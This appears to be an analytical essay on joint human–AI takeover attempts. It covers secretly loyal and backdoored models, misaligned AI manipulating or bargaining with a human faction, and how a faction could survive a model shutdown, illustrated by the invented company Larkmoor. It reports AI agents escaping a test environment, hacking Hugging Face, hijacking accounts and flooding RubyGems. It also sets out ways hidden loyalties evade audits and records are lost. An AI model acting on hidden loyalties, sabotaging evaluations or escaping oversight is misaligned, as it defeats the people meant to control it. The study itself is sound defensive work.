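# Why partial remedies fail against joint human–AI takeover attempts

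## How people and AI systems could seize power together

A joint human–AI takeover is an illegitimate seizure of power, over a state or something larger, by a group of people and one or more AI systems acting together. Nobody has carried one out. Most writing on AI and political power deals with either people who stage a coup using obedient AI or AI systems that escape human control and act for themselves. A joint attempt falls between these because the people and the AI systems each supply something the other lacks.

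The people trying to seize power, including the technical staff who help them, form a faction. The faction and the AI systems whose actions help advance the takeover form a coalition. Its human and AI sides need not share a final goal. A partial remedy removes one side and leaves the other able to act. For example, police can arrest the faction but leave its AI systems running, or a company can shut down the AI systems but leave the faction in office. A joint remedy removes or disables both sides.

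There is no real case of people and AI systems seizing power together to study, so the evidence consists of researchers' arguments, a few written scenarios, experiments on test models with planted loyalties, and figures AI companies have published about their own use of AI. Only the experiments and the company figures are measurements, and neither measures a takeover.

### What each side contributes

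Coups have always needed willing people. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought draws on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book on military coups, to explain how they work. According to Singh, soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so plotters succeed when they convince the armed forces that the coup has already won. They take the radio station, announce that the senior generals are with them, and rely on no opposition being heard. A minority of the army can be enough, but that minority must be willing, and soldiers in mature democracies are mostly loyal to the constitution. The new rulers also need a functioning country afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because dissatisfaction had spread so widely through society.

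AI could loosen both constraints. Davidson argues that plotters could replace reluctant soldiers and officials with AI systems that are far less likely to refuse instructions, and that only some of those systems would have to be loyal to the plotters. It would be enough for 10% to serve them secretly if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

AI systems also bring labour and speed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) forecasts that if AI systems as capable as human experts need no more computation than a human brain, an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each working around the clock. The work AI already does inside AI companies is better documented. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects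 the companies' own figures. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. By November Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that the company merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

Staff review only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's automated monitors flag each week. Senior staff still make the largest decisions, such as whether to release a model, but the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. These figures are not evidence of a faction, but we can infer from them that a takeover may be getting easier, because work that once passed through many engineers, any of whom could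 have objected or gone to the press, increasingly passes through systems that a few people direct.

An AI system holds no office and has no legal standing, but its principal, the person, organisation or office whose interests it serves, can make up for that. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on the hidden goals that AI systems might have, a principal can supply capital, political power, organisational authority, social standing, legal protection, and access to other people and other AI systems. If the principal is a chief executive, the AI can simply suggest actions that a chief executive can take. A faction inside an AI company can also offer access to the training pipeline, meaning the data, code, people and machines that produce a model. That access can be used to shape a successor model, a later model that an earlier one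 trains or that learns from the earlier one's outputs.

### Three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three conditions under which AI would make coups much more likely: singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access. All three conditions presuppose AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, which is well beyond what existed when the three researchers wrote in April 2025.

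A singular loyalty is an AI workforce's open obedience to one or a few leaders, and there may be respectable reasons for it. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief can insist that military robots obey his orders. Under pressure to deploy quickly, the developers may train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. The report also gives a corporate example, in which a company trains its AI engineers to carry out any legal instruction because management thinks further ethical limits would hurt productivity. Those systems would then also obey an instruction to make the next generation of AI systems secretly loyal, which may not break any law.

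An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while advancing someone else's interests, as a human spy does. Forethought considers executives at a leading AI project the most likely beneficiaries, ahead of government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries.

Exclusive access means that a handful of people can use capabilities nobody else has. Rising costs or a government decision to centralise development could reduce the number of leading projects. Within a project, automation could replace the researchers who now need access to the best models, and a chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use for himself. Unlike the loyalties, this risk factor does not depend on ministries or armies having adopted AI. A faction with a large enough lead could use its systems to plan a political campaign, break into military networks or design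 weapons of its own.

The three conditions reinforce one another. Openly obedient systems inside a company can make later systems secretly loyal. Exclusive access to the best research systems makes that tampering harder for outsiders to detect. Secretly loyal systems can then underperform for everyone except their principal, which gives the principal exclusive access to their real abilities.

These are conditions under which a faction gets AI on its side. They don't specify the AI system's own goals, which differ a good deal between coalitions.

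### Secretly loyal models

In the best-studied coalition, somebody builds an AI system to be secretly loyal. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed and deliberately caused disposition to advance a particular principal's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 research agenda, names adversary states and AI company executives as possible principals and classifies secret loyalties along two dimensions.

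One dimension is how widely the loyalty activates. At the narrow end, it stays dormant until a particular word, password or signal from the environment appears. At the wide end, the model assesses every interaction for a chance to help its principal. The other dimension is how freely the model chooses its actions. It may be limited to one predetermined action, or it may judge for itself what would serve the principal best. The two dimensions vary independently, so a model could wait for a password and then act with complete discretion, or it could slant every answer on one topic and do nothing else.

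A model must be highly capable to use discretion on an attacker's behalf. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the attacker specifies a goal and the model has to work out the behaviour. It must represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, judge the risk of detection, and pick an action that fits the situation. A model that can do all this is far more useful to a faction because it can act effectively in circumstances that nobody foresaw.

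In this coalition, the faction first contributes access to the training pipeline, and later its offices, money and legal cover. It also has to stay in contact with the model, because its interests change and the model needs a way to learn them and to tell the faction apart from everyone else. The AI contributes skilled work that would otherwise require a conspiracy of engineers, analysts and officials. It may also have to pass its loyalty on to later models, because the model that a faction corrupts today will probably not be the one in use when the stakes are highest.

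The technology for giving AI systems secret loyalties exists only in part. Lamerton and Roger built the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), and most audits that relied on the models' outward behaviour missed it. (Audits examine a model, its training data or its records for hidden goals or loyalties.) *AI Integrity* (2026) places sophisticated secret loyalties at the hard end of its range of attacks, beyond basic backdoors. It also warns that company executives could face "unprecedented temptation or pressure" to subvert their systems if capabilities suddenly jump.

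An accidental loyalty can also arise by chance in training. Models learn from texts about people and fictional characters, who are often loyal to their creators. Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, possibly because of such a loyalty. An accidental loyalty creates a coalition only if the principal takes advantage of it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* offers the guess that a chief executive who had never sought such loyalty would be more likely to report it, but that "probably at least two" heads of AI companies would side with the AI.

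The most detailed account of a coalition built on loyalty is a fictional scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. In July 2027, the chief executive of an imaginary company, OpenBrain, expects the government to push him aside once it grasps how powerful AI has become. He lacks the technical skill to make the company's models loyal to him and is afraid to ask his engineers, but he has an unmonitored model that refuses no request. A few submissive employees give him the access he still needs, and copies of the model make the changes. By the time the President sets up an oversight committee and the chief executive loses his special access, the newest model, Agent-4, is already loyal to him. It talks ambitious committee members out of their own power grabs and passes its loyalty on to its successor, Agent-5. Suspicious rivals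 insist on audits, which find nothing. The presidency becomes ceremonial, and the chief executive holds the real power.

The chief executive supplies permissions, authority over staff and a seat on the committee, while the AI supplies expertise he would otherwise have had to recruit accomplices for. The committee's reform removes his privileges but leaves the model in place, and it comes too late to matter. The scenario depends on four stated assumptions: developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, nobody can reliably check those goals afterwards, one company has a commanding lead, and its head is hungry for power. AI Futures Project concedes that the first two are in tension and thinks the first may well be false. It also leaves open whether a small group would be more likely to succeed than a lone plotter. More conspirators bring more access and leave fewer potential whistleblowers,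 but powerful AI may make human allies largely unnecessary.

### Narrow backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. AI Futures Project uses the word more broadly, for any secret loyalty. In the narrow sense, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the behaviour in advance, and the model does not represent anyone's interests or plan.

The faction therefore has to supply the strategy, the timing and the trigger, and handle everything that follows once the model has acted. The AI supplies only a single prearranged act, in a place where the faction may have no person of its own. For example, a model that helps to run a logging system could fail to record a certain kind of access. Such an act can decide the outcome if it comes at the right moment, but the danger is limited to what that one model can do while it is in service, and nothing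 happens if nobody uses the trigger. However, anyone who learns the trigger can presumably use the backdoor, including a member of the faction who has fallen out with the others. Developers also cannot count on ordinary safety training to remove it, since hidden behaviour like this has survived such training in experiments.

A faction might need backdoors even if it already had a loyal general-purpose model. Davidson says on AXRP that armies are unlikely to put a company's chatbot in direct charge of drones, and will instead use many specialised systems, which a loyal model might help to design. One of his reasons for hope is that it could be technically infeasible to make hundreds of interacting weapons systems loyal to one small group while contractors and military security staff are watching.

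### Misaligned AI, with and without a bargain

A misaligned AI pursues goals that neither its developers nor its apparent principal intended. If those goals are strange enough, no person shares them. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, the AI can then get human help either by manipulating people or by making deals with those who want something else in return.

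A manipulative AI helps a faction until it can act for itself. The faction believes the AI is loyal, or at least obedient. It contributes the same things as before, and some it would never knowingly give. It puts the AI into ministries and armed forces, weakens the oversight that might have exposed the AI, and lets the AI work on its own successors. The AI does real work for the faction as long as the faction's progress suits the AI's own ends. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think such a coup might well succeed temporarily, until the AI systems seize power themselves. They add that people are less likely to attempt one with AI that is obviously misaligned.

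Pistillo and colleagues describe how a misaligned AI system inside a company could influence training so that more capable successors share its misalignment, and sabotage the evaluations that would reveal this. They call the result a misalignment cycle. No company has reported a completed cycle. Their argument doesn't depend on a human faction helping the system, but a faction would presumably make the cycle easier, because people with authority would be keeping inspectors away for their own reasons.

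In an explicit bargain, the faction knows that the AI has different goals and makes a deal with it. Hardly anything has been published on this. A reader's comment beneath *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* sketches a case in which a chief executive strikes a deal with a misaligned model, which then behaves for a time as if it were secretly loyal. The loyalty would exist only in the agreement, not in the model's weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model). The rest of this paragraph is inference. The faction could offer computing power, protection from shutdown or a say in the design of the successor model, and the AI could offer its work and its silence. No court would enforce the terms, so each party would have to rely on the other's continuing need for it. Auditors who searched the model for a built-in loyalty to the chief executive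 would be looking for something it does not have.

### The double cross

These possibilities create a problem for the plotters. A faction trying to seize power through AI must give its systems control over weapons, networks or the training of their successors. It cannot easily surround them with human supervisors, because most people would oppose the plan and some would report it, so it has to trust the AI. But a system that can hide one loyalty from every outside examiner may also be able to hide a different goal from the faction. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested to Davidson that this was a reason for hope, because a company that had built a secretly loyal model ought to worry that the model was only pretending and would keep any power it won.

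The public loses if the AI has any hidden goal, and the plotters win only if that goal is exactly the one they meant to give it, so both can lose. AI Futures Project observes that a chief executive who seizes power with loyal AI looks basically the same from the outside as one whom the AI exploits and later turns on.

Some plotters might give up for this reason. Filan imagined the head of an AI company who is 95% sure of the model's loyalty. That person already has a comfortable life, and more power may not be worth a 5% chance of causing an AI takeover. AI Futures Project also suggests that the risk could deter plotters. Finnveden adds that measures against secret loyalties may make an AI takeover less likely too, since fewer people would attempt the handover of power that exposes them to betrayal.

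Davidson was not persuaded that fear of misalignment would strongly deter a company from such a plot. A model that can deceive may not be inclined to deceive its makers, and the company may have good evidence about whether it is. The company could hold back some sophisticated tests and never train the model to pass them, so that the model could fool outside auditors but not the company. He also expects secret loyalties to become feasible before unaided scheming, because a large research effort would go into creating them, whereas a model scheming unaided has to work everything out alone. A company that already sells its models to everybody has also accepted some risk of misalignment, and a plot may add little to it. Filan replied that plotters would have to push their AI into the armed forces faster than they otherwise would, and Davidson agreed that this should give companies pause to the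 extent that they fear misalignment.

Some people would take the gamble knowing the risk. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, many attackers might tolerate a 90% risk of AI takeover in exchange for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. Those numbers don't come from a survey or experiment, and Filan's contented executive is also hypothetical. Fear of a double cross probably works best as a deterrent on people who take misalignment seriously and have much to lose by acting. It would do little to restrain someone who considers the technical problem solved, or who, like the head of OpenBrain, expects to lose his position anyway. This fear may reduce the number of attempts, but people who go ahead anyway may be mistaken about what kind of coalition they are in.

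### An invented example: Larkmoor

Larkmoor is a fictional AI company, invented for illustration. Four of its people form a faction: the chief executive, the head of post-training (the late stage of training that shapes a model's character), the head of model testing, and the director of government contracts. The two technical posts follow Davidson's remark on AXRP that an ideal plot would unite the staff who could instil a loyalty with the staff whose job is to detect it.

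Three organisations use the company's current model, Tern. At Larkmoor, it writes most of the research code and monitors the work of other AI agents. A ministry uses it over the internet, on Larkmoor's servers, to draft policy papers and sort incoming intelligence. A defence contractor has its own copy of the weights on a closed network, where Tern helps design control software for drones. Larkmoor is also training a successor, Tern 2, partly on data that Tern writes and filters.

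In the basic version of the story, the four have made Tern secretly loyal to the chief executive. He provides authority and money, and the director of government contracts provides the relationships that brought Tern into the ministry and the contractor's design office. The two technical heads provide clean test results and access to the training pipeline. Tern does work that would otherwise take several hundred people, whom the four could never have recruited safely, and it can influence Tern 2.

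The same people and machines could be working together on different terms. Tern might have no loyalty at all, only a backdoor whose trigger the head of post-training knows. It might be misaligned and helping the four for its own purposes, while all of them wrongly believe it is loyal. Or the chief executive might have discovered the misalignment and made a private bargain with Tern, while his three colleagues still believe it is loyal.

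## Why identifying one culprit can end the search for the other

Someone investigating Larkmoor would start with one odd thing rather than a list of possible coalitions. It might be a message in which the chief executive and the head of model testing discuss which officials to push out of the ministry, or a batch of intelligence summaries from which Tern has dropped everything unfavourable to Larkmoor. An investigator would suspect the two people after reading the message, or the model after noticing the gaps in the summaries. Either lead could produce a correct finding against one culprit, and the case could then close with the other still at work.

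### How an inquiry settles on one explanation

Human plotters leave messages, payments and contracts, which detectives and accountants can interpret. For tampering with a model, *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* lists logs, training data, changes to the weights and the code's edit history, which take machine-learning engineers to interpret. Nobody has investigated a joint takeover, so the effects of this division of labour can only be inferred. The police could build a sound criminal case against Larkmoor's four without anyone examining Tern's training data, and engineers could trace the slanted summaries to a flaw in post-training without asking who gained from it. Records of who changed the training pipeline, and when, would connect the two inquiries, but each team might assume that the other should examine them.

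Once an explanation covers the known facts, people have little reason to keep looking. In May 2026, packages containing pages copied from London council websites flooded RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. The security company Socket considered several explanations, reported in The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026): spam, an experimental worm, an automated scraper, a deliberate test of how to abuse the repository, and an attacker showing off against government systems. The reported explanations did not include AI agents acting on their own. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) concluded in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that the packages came from OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI confirmed it.

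Some of the clues had been public since May. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or as their author. The agents had also fetched 49 of the same files as another group of OpenAI agents, which had taken over a German wiki. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned their AI was responsible only after outsiders had worked it out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. As late as September, RubyGems said it could not determine whether AI agents had made the packages, The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* reports.

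In the RubyGems case, experienced analysts explained what AI agents had done by the kinds of culprit they already knew. No faction took part, so the case is not an example of a coalition. Kitts and colleagues could later say whose agents these were but not why the agents had acted as they did, a gap that would matter more in a takeover. They worked from the public packages and had no record of the agents' reasoning.

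In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Experts quoted in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) disagreed about whom to blame. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said people had decided to switch off safeguards, and objected that talk of an AI acting on its own takes some of the blame off OpenAI. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University called the attack "almost entirely self-directed". Both could be right, since people loosened the safeguards and told the models to try complex attacks, and the models apparently chose the target themselves. Public argument still tends to treat such accounts as rivals. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a cycle in which reports of frightening agents give way to "debunkings"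 that blame poor programming or lax security.

### What the first culprit implies about a second

Suppose investigators are sure that someone has attempted a takeover, and they consider three explanations. The first is a human-only plot, in which a faction acts without any AI system that responders would need to disable. The second is an AI-only takeover, in which no people are trying to seize power alongside the AI. The third is a coalition of humans and AI. Before seeing any evidence, the investigators assign these probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20%, which are invented for illustration.

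Proof that a faction took part rules out the AI-only explanation. The human-only plot and the coalition originally had a combined probability of 65%, with the coalition at 20%, so the coalition's probability rises to 0.20/0.65, or about 31%. If the investigators instead prove that the AI acted against its operators, that rules out the human-only plot, and the coalition's probability rises to 0.20/0.55, or about 36%.

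| Explanation | Before evidence | Faction proved | AI's hostile acts proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only plot | 45% | 69% | 0% |
| AI-only takeover | 35% | 0% | 64% |
| Coalition | 20% | 31% | 36% |

Proof of a faction lowers the chance that an AI system was part of the attempt from 55% (the AI-only and coalition explanations combined) to 31%, so an investigator has reason to worry less about the AI. But it also raises by half the chance that the attempt has two sides, and that arresting the faction will therefore be only a partial remedy. Finding the first culprit is thus a reason to look harder for the second. An investigator who stops here will be wrong almost one time in three, and the mistake would leave an AI system free to continue.

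The calculation assumes that the three explanations are the only ones and exclude each other, that the proof is conclusive, and that it is equally likely to turn up in a coalition and in the single-culprit case that remains. To see what happens when the last two assumptions fail, let *h*, *a* and *c* be the chances of finding this evidence of a faction if the truth is a human-only plot, an AI-only takeover or a coalition. Then:

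P(coalition | evidence) = 0.20*c* / (0.45*h* + 0.35*a* + 0.20*c*)

The 31% comes from setting *h* and *c* to 1 and *a* to 0. But a coalition may be better at hiding its people, because it needs fewer accomplices who could become witnesses. If investigators would find proof in 80% of human-only plots (*h* = 0.8) but only 40% of coalitions (*c* = 0.4), finding it lowers the coalition's probability slightly from its starting value, to 18%. With these starting figures, proof makes a coalition less likely whenever *c* is less than about 56% of *h*.

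The inference also weakens if the evidence could be false. If an AI acting alone would produce equally convincing evidence against people half the time, the probability of a coalition rises only to 24%, and the AI-only explanation still has a 21% probability. If the evidence is equally likely under all three explanations, the probabilities don't change.

Evidence against the AI has a similar weakness. An AI system that openly obeys a faction in charge of the company may never act against its operators, because the faction's members are its operators. Coalitions of that kind would therefore produce proof of an AI acting against its operators less often. If coalitions produced such proof at less than about 44% of the rate for AI-only takeovers, finding it would be evidence against a coalition.

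The list of explanations might also be incomplete. A group of people and a misaligned AI could attempt separate takeovers at the same time, or the inquiry might have found a fraud and a software fault with no takeover behind either. Investigators who find two culprits still have to show that one's actions helped the other.

### False explanations from either side

A faction can blame a malfunction. At Larkmoor, the chief executive could announce the slanted summaries himself, apologise for a flaw in post-training and put the head of post-training in charge of the repair. Almost everything in the announcement would be true. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that people seeking power may deliberately obscure what is going on, and that those in authority may be able to remove safeguards that get in their way. *How do intentional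 secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes a hypothetical employee who claims to have built a disloyal model for research and says its transcripts must have leaked into the training data. According to the essay, this more technical excuse would probably not survive scrutiny.

A faction can also use a story about human culprits to gain access to the model. In the scenario from AI Futures Project, the chief executive gets the access he needs to make the AI disloyal by telling a few of his staff that he is running a confidential investigation into insider threats. They believe him because the company has recently discovered Chinese spies.

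An AI system could produce records that implicate people. No AI is known to have framed anyone for an attempt to seize power, but AI agents have already acted under other people's names. The Straits Times reports that in May 2026 OpenAI's agents hijacked two Hugging Face users' accounts and sent unusually formatted files through them, apparently to probe the company's network. Anyone who read only the account names in the logs would have suspected the two users. Nobody has suggested that the agents meant to incriminate them, but a system that keeps an organisation's logs and drafts its letters would presumably have the means to do this on purpose.

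An AI might also have a motive to expose its human accomplices. A misaligned AI could use an investigation to get rid of a faction it no longer needed, and a secretly loyal one could sacrifice a minor accomplice to protect its principal. Neither would always have to forge evidence. Tern could give the police genuine messages between Larkmoor's four conspirators, and the police would then arrest the right people on good evidence, with little reason to suspect the system that provided it.

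Before accepting a single explanation, investigators can ask whether the accused could have done all the work. A case against Larkmoor's four alone would leave most of the labour unexplained. A malfunction that repeatedly favours the same company needs more explanation than a random one. If the evidence comes from records that the AI system could edit, investigators need confirmation from a source it doesn't control, such as a bank's own copy or a witness.

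### A model's loyalty does not prove its beneficiary's guilt

If engineers found that Tern was loyal to Larkmoor's chief executive, they would know whom the model served, but not whether anyone had made it loyal on purpose, or who. They might still think they had identified both culprits. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes several ways a loyalty could arise by accident. Advancing the chief executive's interests is a simple goal for a model that knows which company made it. Doing so may also happen to earn the model high scores in training, which would then reinforce the goal without anyone intending it.

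Grok's searches for Elon Musk's views show how hard it is to tell whether a person, the AI or both are responsible for a behavior. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, searched for his views only some of the time. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer referred to Musk's views. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) adds that TechCrunch got the same result on several other controversial topics, and that the model's visible reasoning explicitly mentioned looking for Musk's views.

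An investigator could have suspected Musk of ordering this, since he controlled the company and had deliberately tried to make Grok challenge what he considers the technology industry's "woke" orthodoxy. But The Decoder (2025) found no official instruction telling Grok to follow him. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended the behaviour. He suggested that Grok, when asked for its own opinion, looked for earlier statements by itself or its owner.

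xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, in a statement that Willison quotes. The model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but it knew that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order to align itself with the company. xAI had by then changed Grok's standing instructions to tell it that this was not the desired policy. The company had an obvious interest in an innocent explanation, though Willison had reached a similar one independently. Nobody has shown that Musk asked for the behaviour, and it was conspicuous enough for users to notice within days.

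A model's loyalty to an employee is stronger evidence against that employee in some cases than in others. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, a loyalty that resembles any other language model quirk may justify a closer look at the model, but not at the employee. The more prominent the employee is in the training data, the weaker the evidence against them. A loyalty that seems designed to escape notice is much stronger evidence.

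By that standard, a loyalty to Larkmoor's famous chief executive would be weak evidence against him, but a loyalty to the director of government contracts, whom few texts mention, would be much harder to attribute to chance. Even then, someone else might have instilled it, perhaps to incriminate the director. A prosecutor would need evidence connecting a person to the change in the model, such as an entry in the pipeline's records. An accidental loyalty leaves no such entry, because nobody tampered with anything. But if accidental loyalties turn out to be common, plotters will be able to pass off deliberate ones as accidents.

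### Forecasts that keep the dangers apart

The published forecasts would not give investigators better starting figures than 45, 35 and 20, because they separate human and AI takeovers by design. Forethought published one of these forecasts, *Paths to extreme power concentration*, in November 2026 under its author's username, nonplus. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. Most of that risk involves a head of government, and one of the two largest routes is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. The figure is based on gut estimates and a simple model. It assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers have solved alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

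Members of AI Futures Project have guessed at the chance that the chief executive of an AI company will use AI to become dictator, assuming no AI takeover happens. Their guesses range from 2% to 20%, and they think the chance is higher if a group of plotters counts as well.

Forecasts of AI takeover leave out the human plotters. Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, considers an AI takeover about as likely as not if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026).

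These numbers cannot simply be added, because the range from AI Futures Project applies only to futures without an AI takeover. If the chance of an AI takeover were 50%, for example, that range would come to between 1% and 10% of all possible futures.

The assumptions are reasonable for forecasting what people might do with AI even if the technical problem of controlling it goes away. But they sort takeovers by who ends up in charge, whereas an investigator needs to know who took part. Imagine a chief executive who comes to power with the help of a misaligned AI, which then pushes him aside. Forethought's assumption and AI Futures Project's condition both exclude this case. It would presumably count towards Christiano's estimate, but nothing there would show that it began with a human plot. If the AI had stayed loyal, the same plot would have counted as a human takeover.

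### Whether the distinction matters

Some people who work on these risks reject the division between human and AI takeovers. Rose Hadshar reports two of their objections in *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours. One is that most takeovers would involve both human and AI power-seeking, so the difference would look blurry at the time. The other is that it hardly matters whether a human or an AI ends up in charge, because most of the value of the future is lost either way. Hadshar heard these objections from others and gives no figures for them.

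If the first objection is correct, 20% is much too low a starting probability for a coalition. Suppose investigators began at 60%, with 25% for a human-only plot and 15% for an AI-only takeover. Proof of a human faction would rule out an AI-only takeover and raise the probability of a coalition to 0.60/0.85, or about 71%, so closing the case after the arrests would usually be a mistake. Unclear evidence would itself be a reason to keep both explanations open.

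The second objection is only about how bad the outcome would be, and not everyone accepts it. Hadshar also mentions an argument that any dictator would eventually reflect on morality and come to pursue the good, which would make human rule preferable to rule by an AI with alien goals. But even if the two outcomes were equally bad, responders would have to choose what to do while they could still prevent either, and that choice depends on who is taking part in the attempt.

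Arrests could end a human-only plot, but in an AI-only takeover they would put innocent people in prison and leave the AI running. Disabling the AI could be enough to stop an AI-only takeover, but it would not stop a human faction that had never depended on the AI. A coalition calls for both measures. The threat of punishment may deter a person from tampering with a model, since they could lose their career and freedom, but *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that punishment cannot deter a training process that produces a hidden goal by accident.

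## Shutting down the models while the faction stays in place

Suppose Larkmoor's inquiry concludes that a flaw in Tern caused the slanted intelligence summaries, and the company shuts the model down. This remedy is partial if the four conspirators keep their jobs. How much the faction loses depends on how the company shuts Tern down, because "shutdown" can mean at least five different acts.

### What "shutdown" can mean

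The mildest option is to revoke access. The company cancels the accounts and keys that certain people use to reach the model, or that the model uses to reach email, files and servers. The model keeps running for everybody else. A conspirator who loses an account can borrow a colleague's, and one who manages the staff who issue keys can get a new key.

Stopping the running copies ends the model's current work, but the weights stay in storage, so anyone who has them and enough computing power can start the model again. The faction also keeps whatever the copies had already created, such as software, plans and accounts on other systems.

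A company can also withdraw a model from its customers. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Withdrawal would remove a disloyal model from ministries and armies, but the company would still have the weights. If it kept using the model internally, a faction inside the company could even benefit, because its members would be among the few people who still had access.

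Deleting the weights destroys the model only if the company finds every copy, including backups, versions saved during training and copies that customers hold. Even then, the faction keeps the data, code and machines that produced the model, and can train another if it can pay for the computing power. Deletion also destroys evidence, because auditors can no longer examine the model.

Retraining changes the weights so that the model no longer shows the behaviour that exposed it. The trainers can check for the behaviour they know about, but they may leave other hidden behaviour in place. They also need access to the training pipeline, and if they belong to the faction, retraining gives them an official reason to alter the model again.

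Shutting down the models doesn't take away anyone's office or money. A faction that still has both can hire engineers, rent computing power and adapt another model, such as one of the company's older models or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

### Shutting down Tern

Larkmoor's chief executive announces the fault himself and promises a complete shutdown. The board sets up an inquiry. The inquiry needs people who understand Tern, so the heads of post-training and model testing join it. The chief executive comments on the inquiry's drafts, and the director of government contracts answers the ministry's questions.

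On the first day, Larkmoor cuts off the ministry's access. Officials go back to sorting intelligence themselves, and the director promises them a better model within a few months. The personal relationships that brought Tern into the ministry are still there.

Engineers then stop the copies of Tern inside Larkmoor. Tern had been monitoring the company's other AI agents, so Larkmoor must either stop those agents too or find another monitor. The head of model testing suggests using an older model, and nobody outside the faction knows enough about it to object.

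The defence contractor is harder to deal with because it runs its own copy of the weights on a closed network. Larkmoor cannot turn Tern off from outside, so it has to ask the contractor, which agrees after a week. The drone control software that Tern helped to design remains in use, since turning off a model does not change the code it has already written.

Meanwhile the inquiry has more logs than anyone can read. The two technical heads recommend keeping the records of the intelligence summaries, which the ministry complained about, and letting the rest expire on the normal schedule. The rest includes the records of who changed Tern's post-training and when, so that evidence would disappear without anyone having to forge or secretly delete anything.

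The chief executive next orders the company to delete Tern's weights. The deletion looks decisive, and it prevents outside auditors from ever testing Tern for loyalty to him. The head of post-training keeps one checkpoint from training, filed as ordinary research data.

Finally, Larkmoor finishes Tern 2. The model has learned partly from data that Tern wrote and filtered, so it may have picked up some of Tern's hidden traits. The head of post-training oversees the work, the head of model testing certifies the result, and the ministry accepts it. The four have lost one model and some months, but they have learned which behaviour attracted attention.

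The story assumes that every choice favors the faction. A real company would have engineers outside the plot, board members and customers with their own experts, and any of them could insist on keeping the logs or the weights. But they would need a reason to distrust the people in charge of the repair, and they wouldn't have one if they believed the problem was a malfunction.

### The staff a faction needs most

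Larkmoor's four conspirators are not equally important to a second attempt. Similarly, a dictator who replaced his officials with AI would still need engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain the systems. He could not judge their work himself, so he would come to depend on a smaller group of people whom he understood less well.

Governments already compete to keep technology workers. When IT specialists began leaving Russia after February 2022, the Kremlin gave them deferments from conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. An AI system may need only a few engineers, but a government cannot know in advance which ones, so it has to keep many.

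After a shutdown, the head of post-training is probably the most valuable of the four faction members at Larkmoor, because that person still knows how to give a model a hidden loyalty. The head of model testing can get the next model past the company's checks. The faction could more easily replace the director of government contracts, and might even find another senior sponsor if the chief executive left.

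A shutdown would do the most damage to a faction that has no technical members and relies on AI for technical skill. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the head of OpenBrain left the technical work to copies of a model. If someone had shut those copies down early enough, he would have needed his engineers. More factions may come to depend on AI in this way as it takes over more of the work of training models. But such a faction would recover quickly if it could get another capable model that would comply with any request.

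### The lost deterrent

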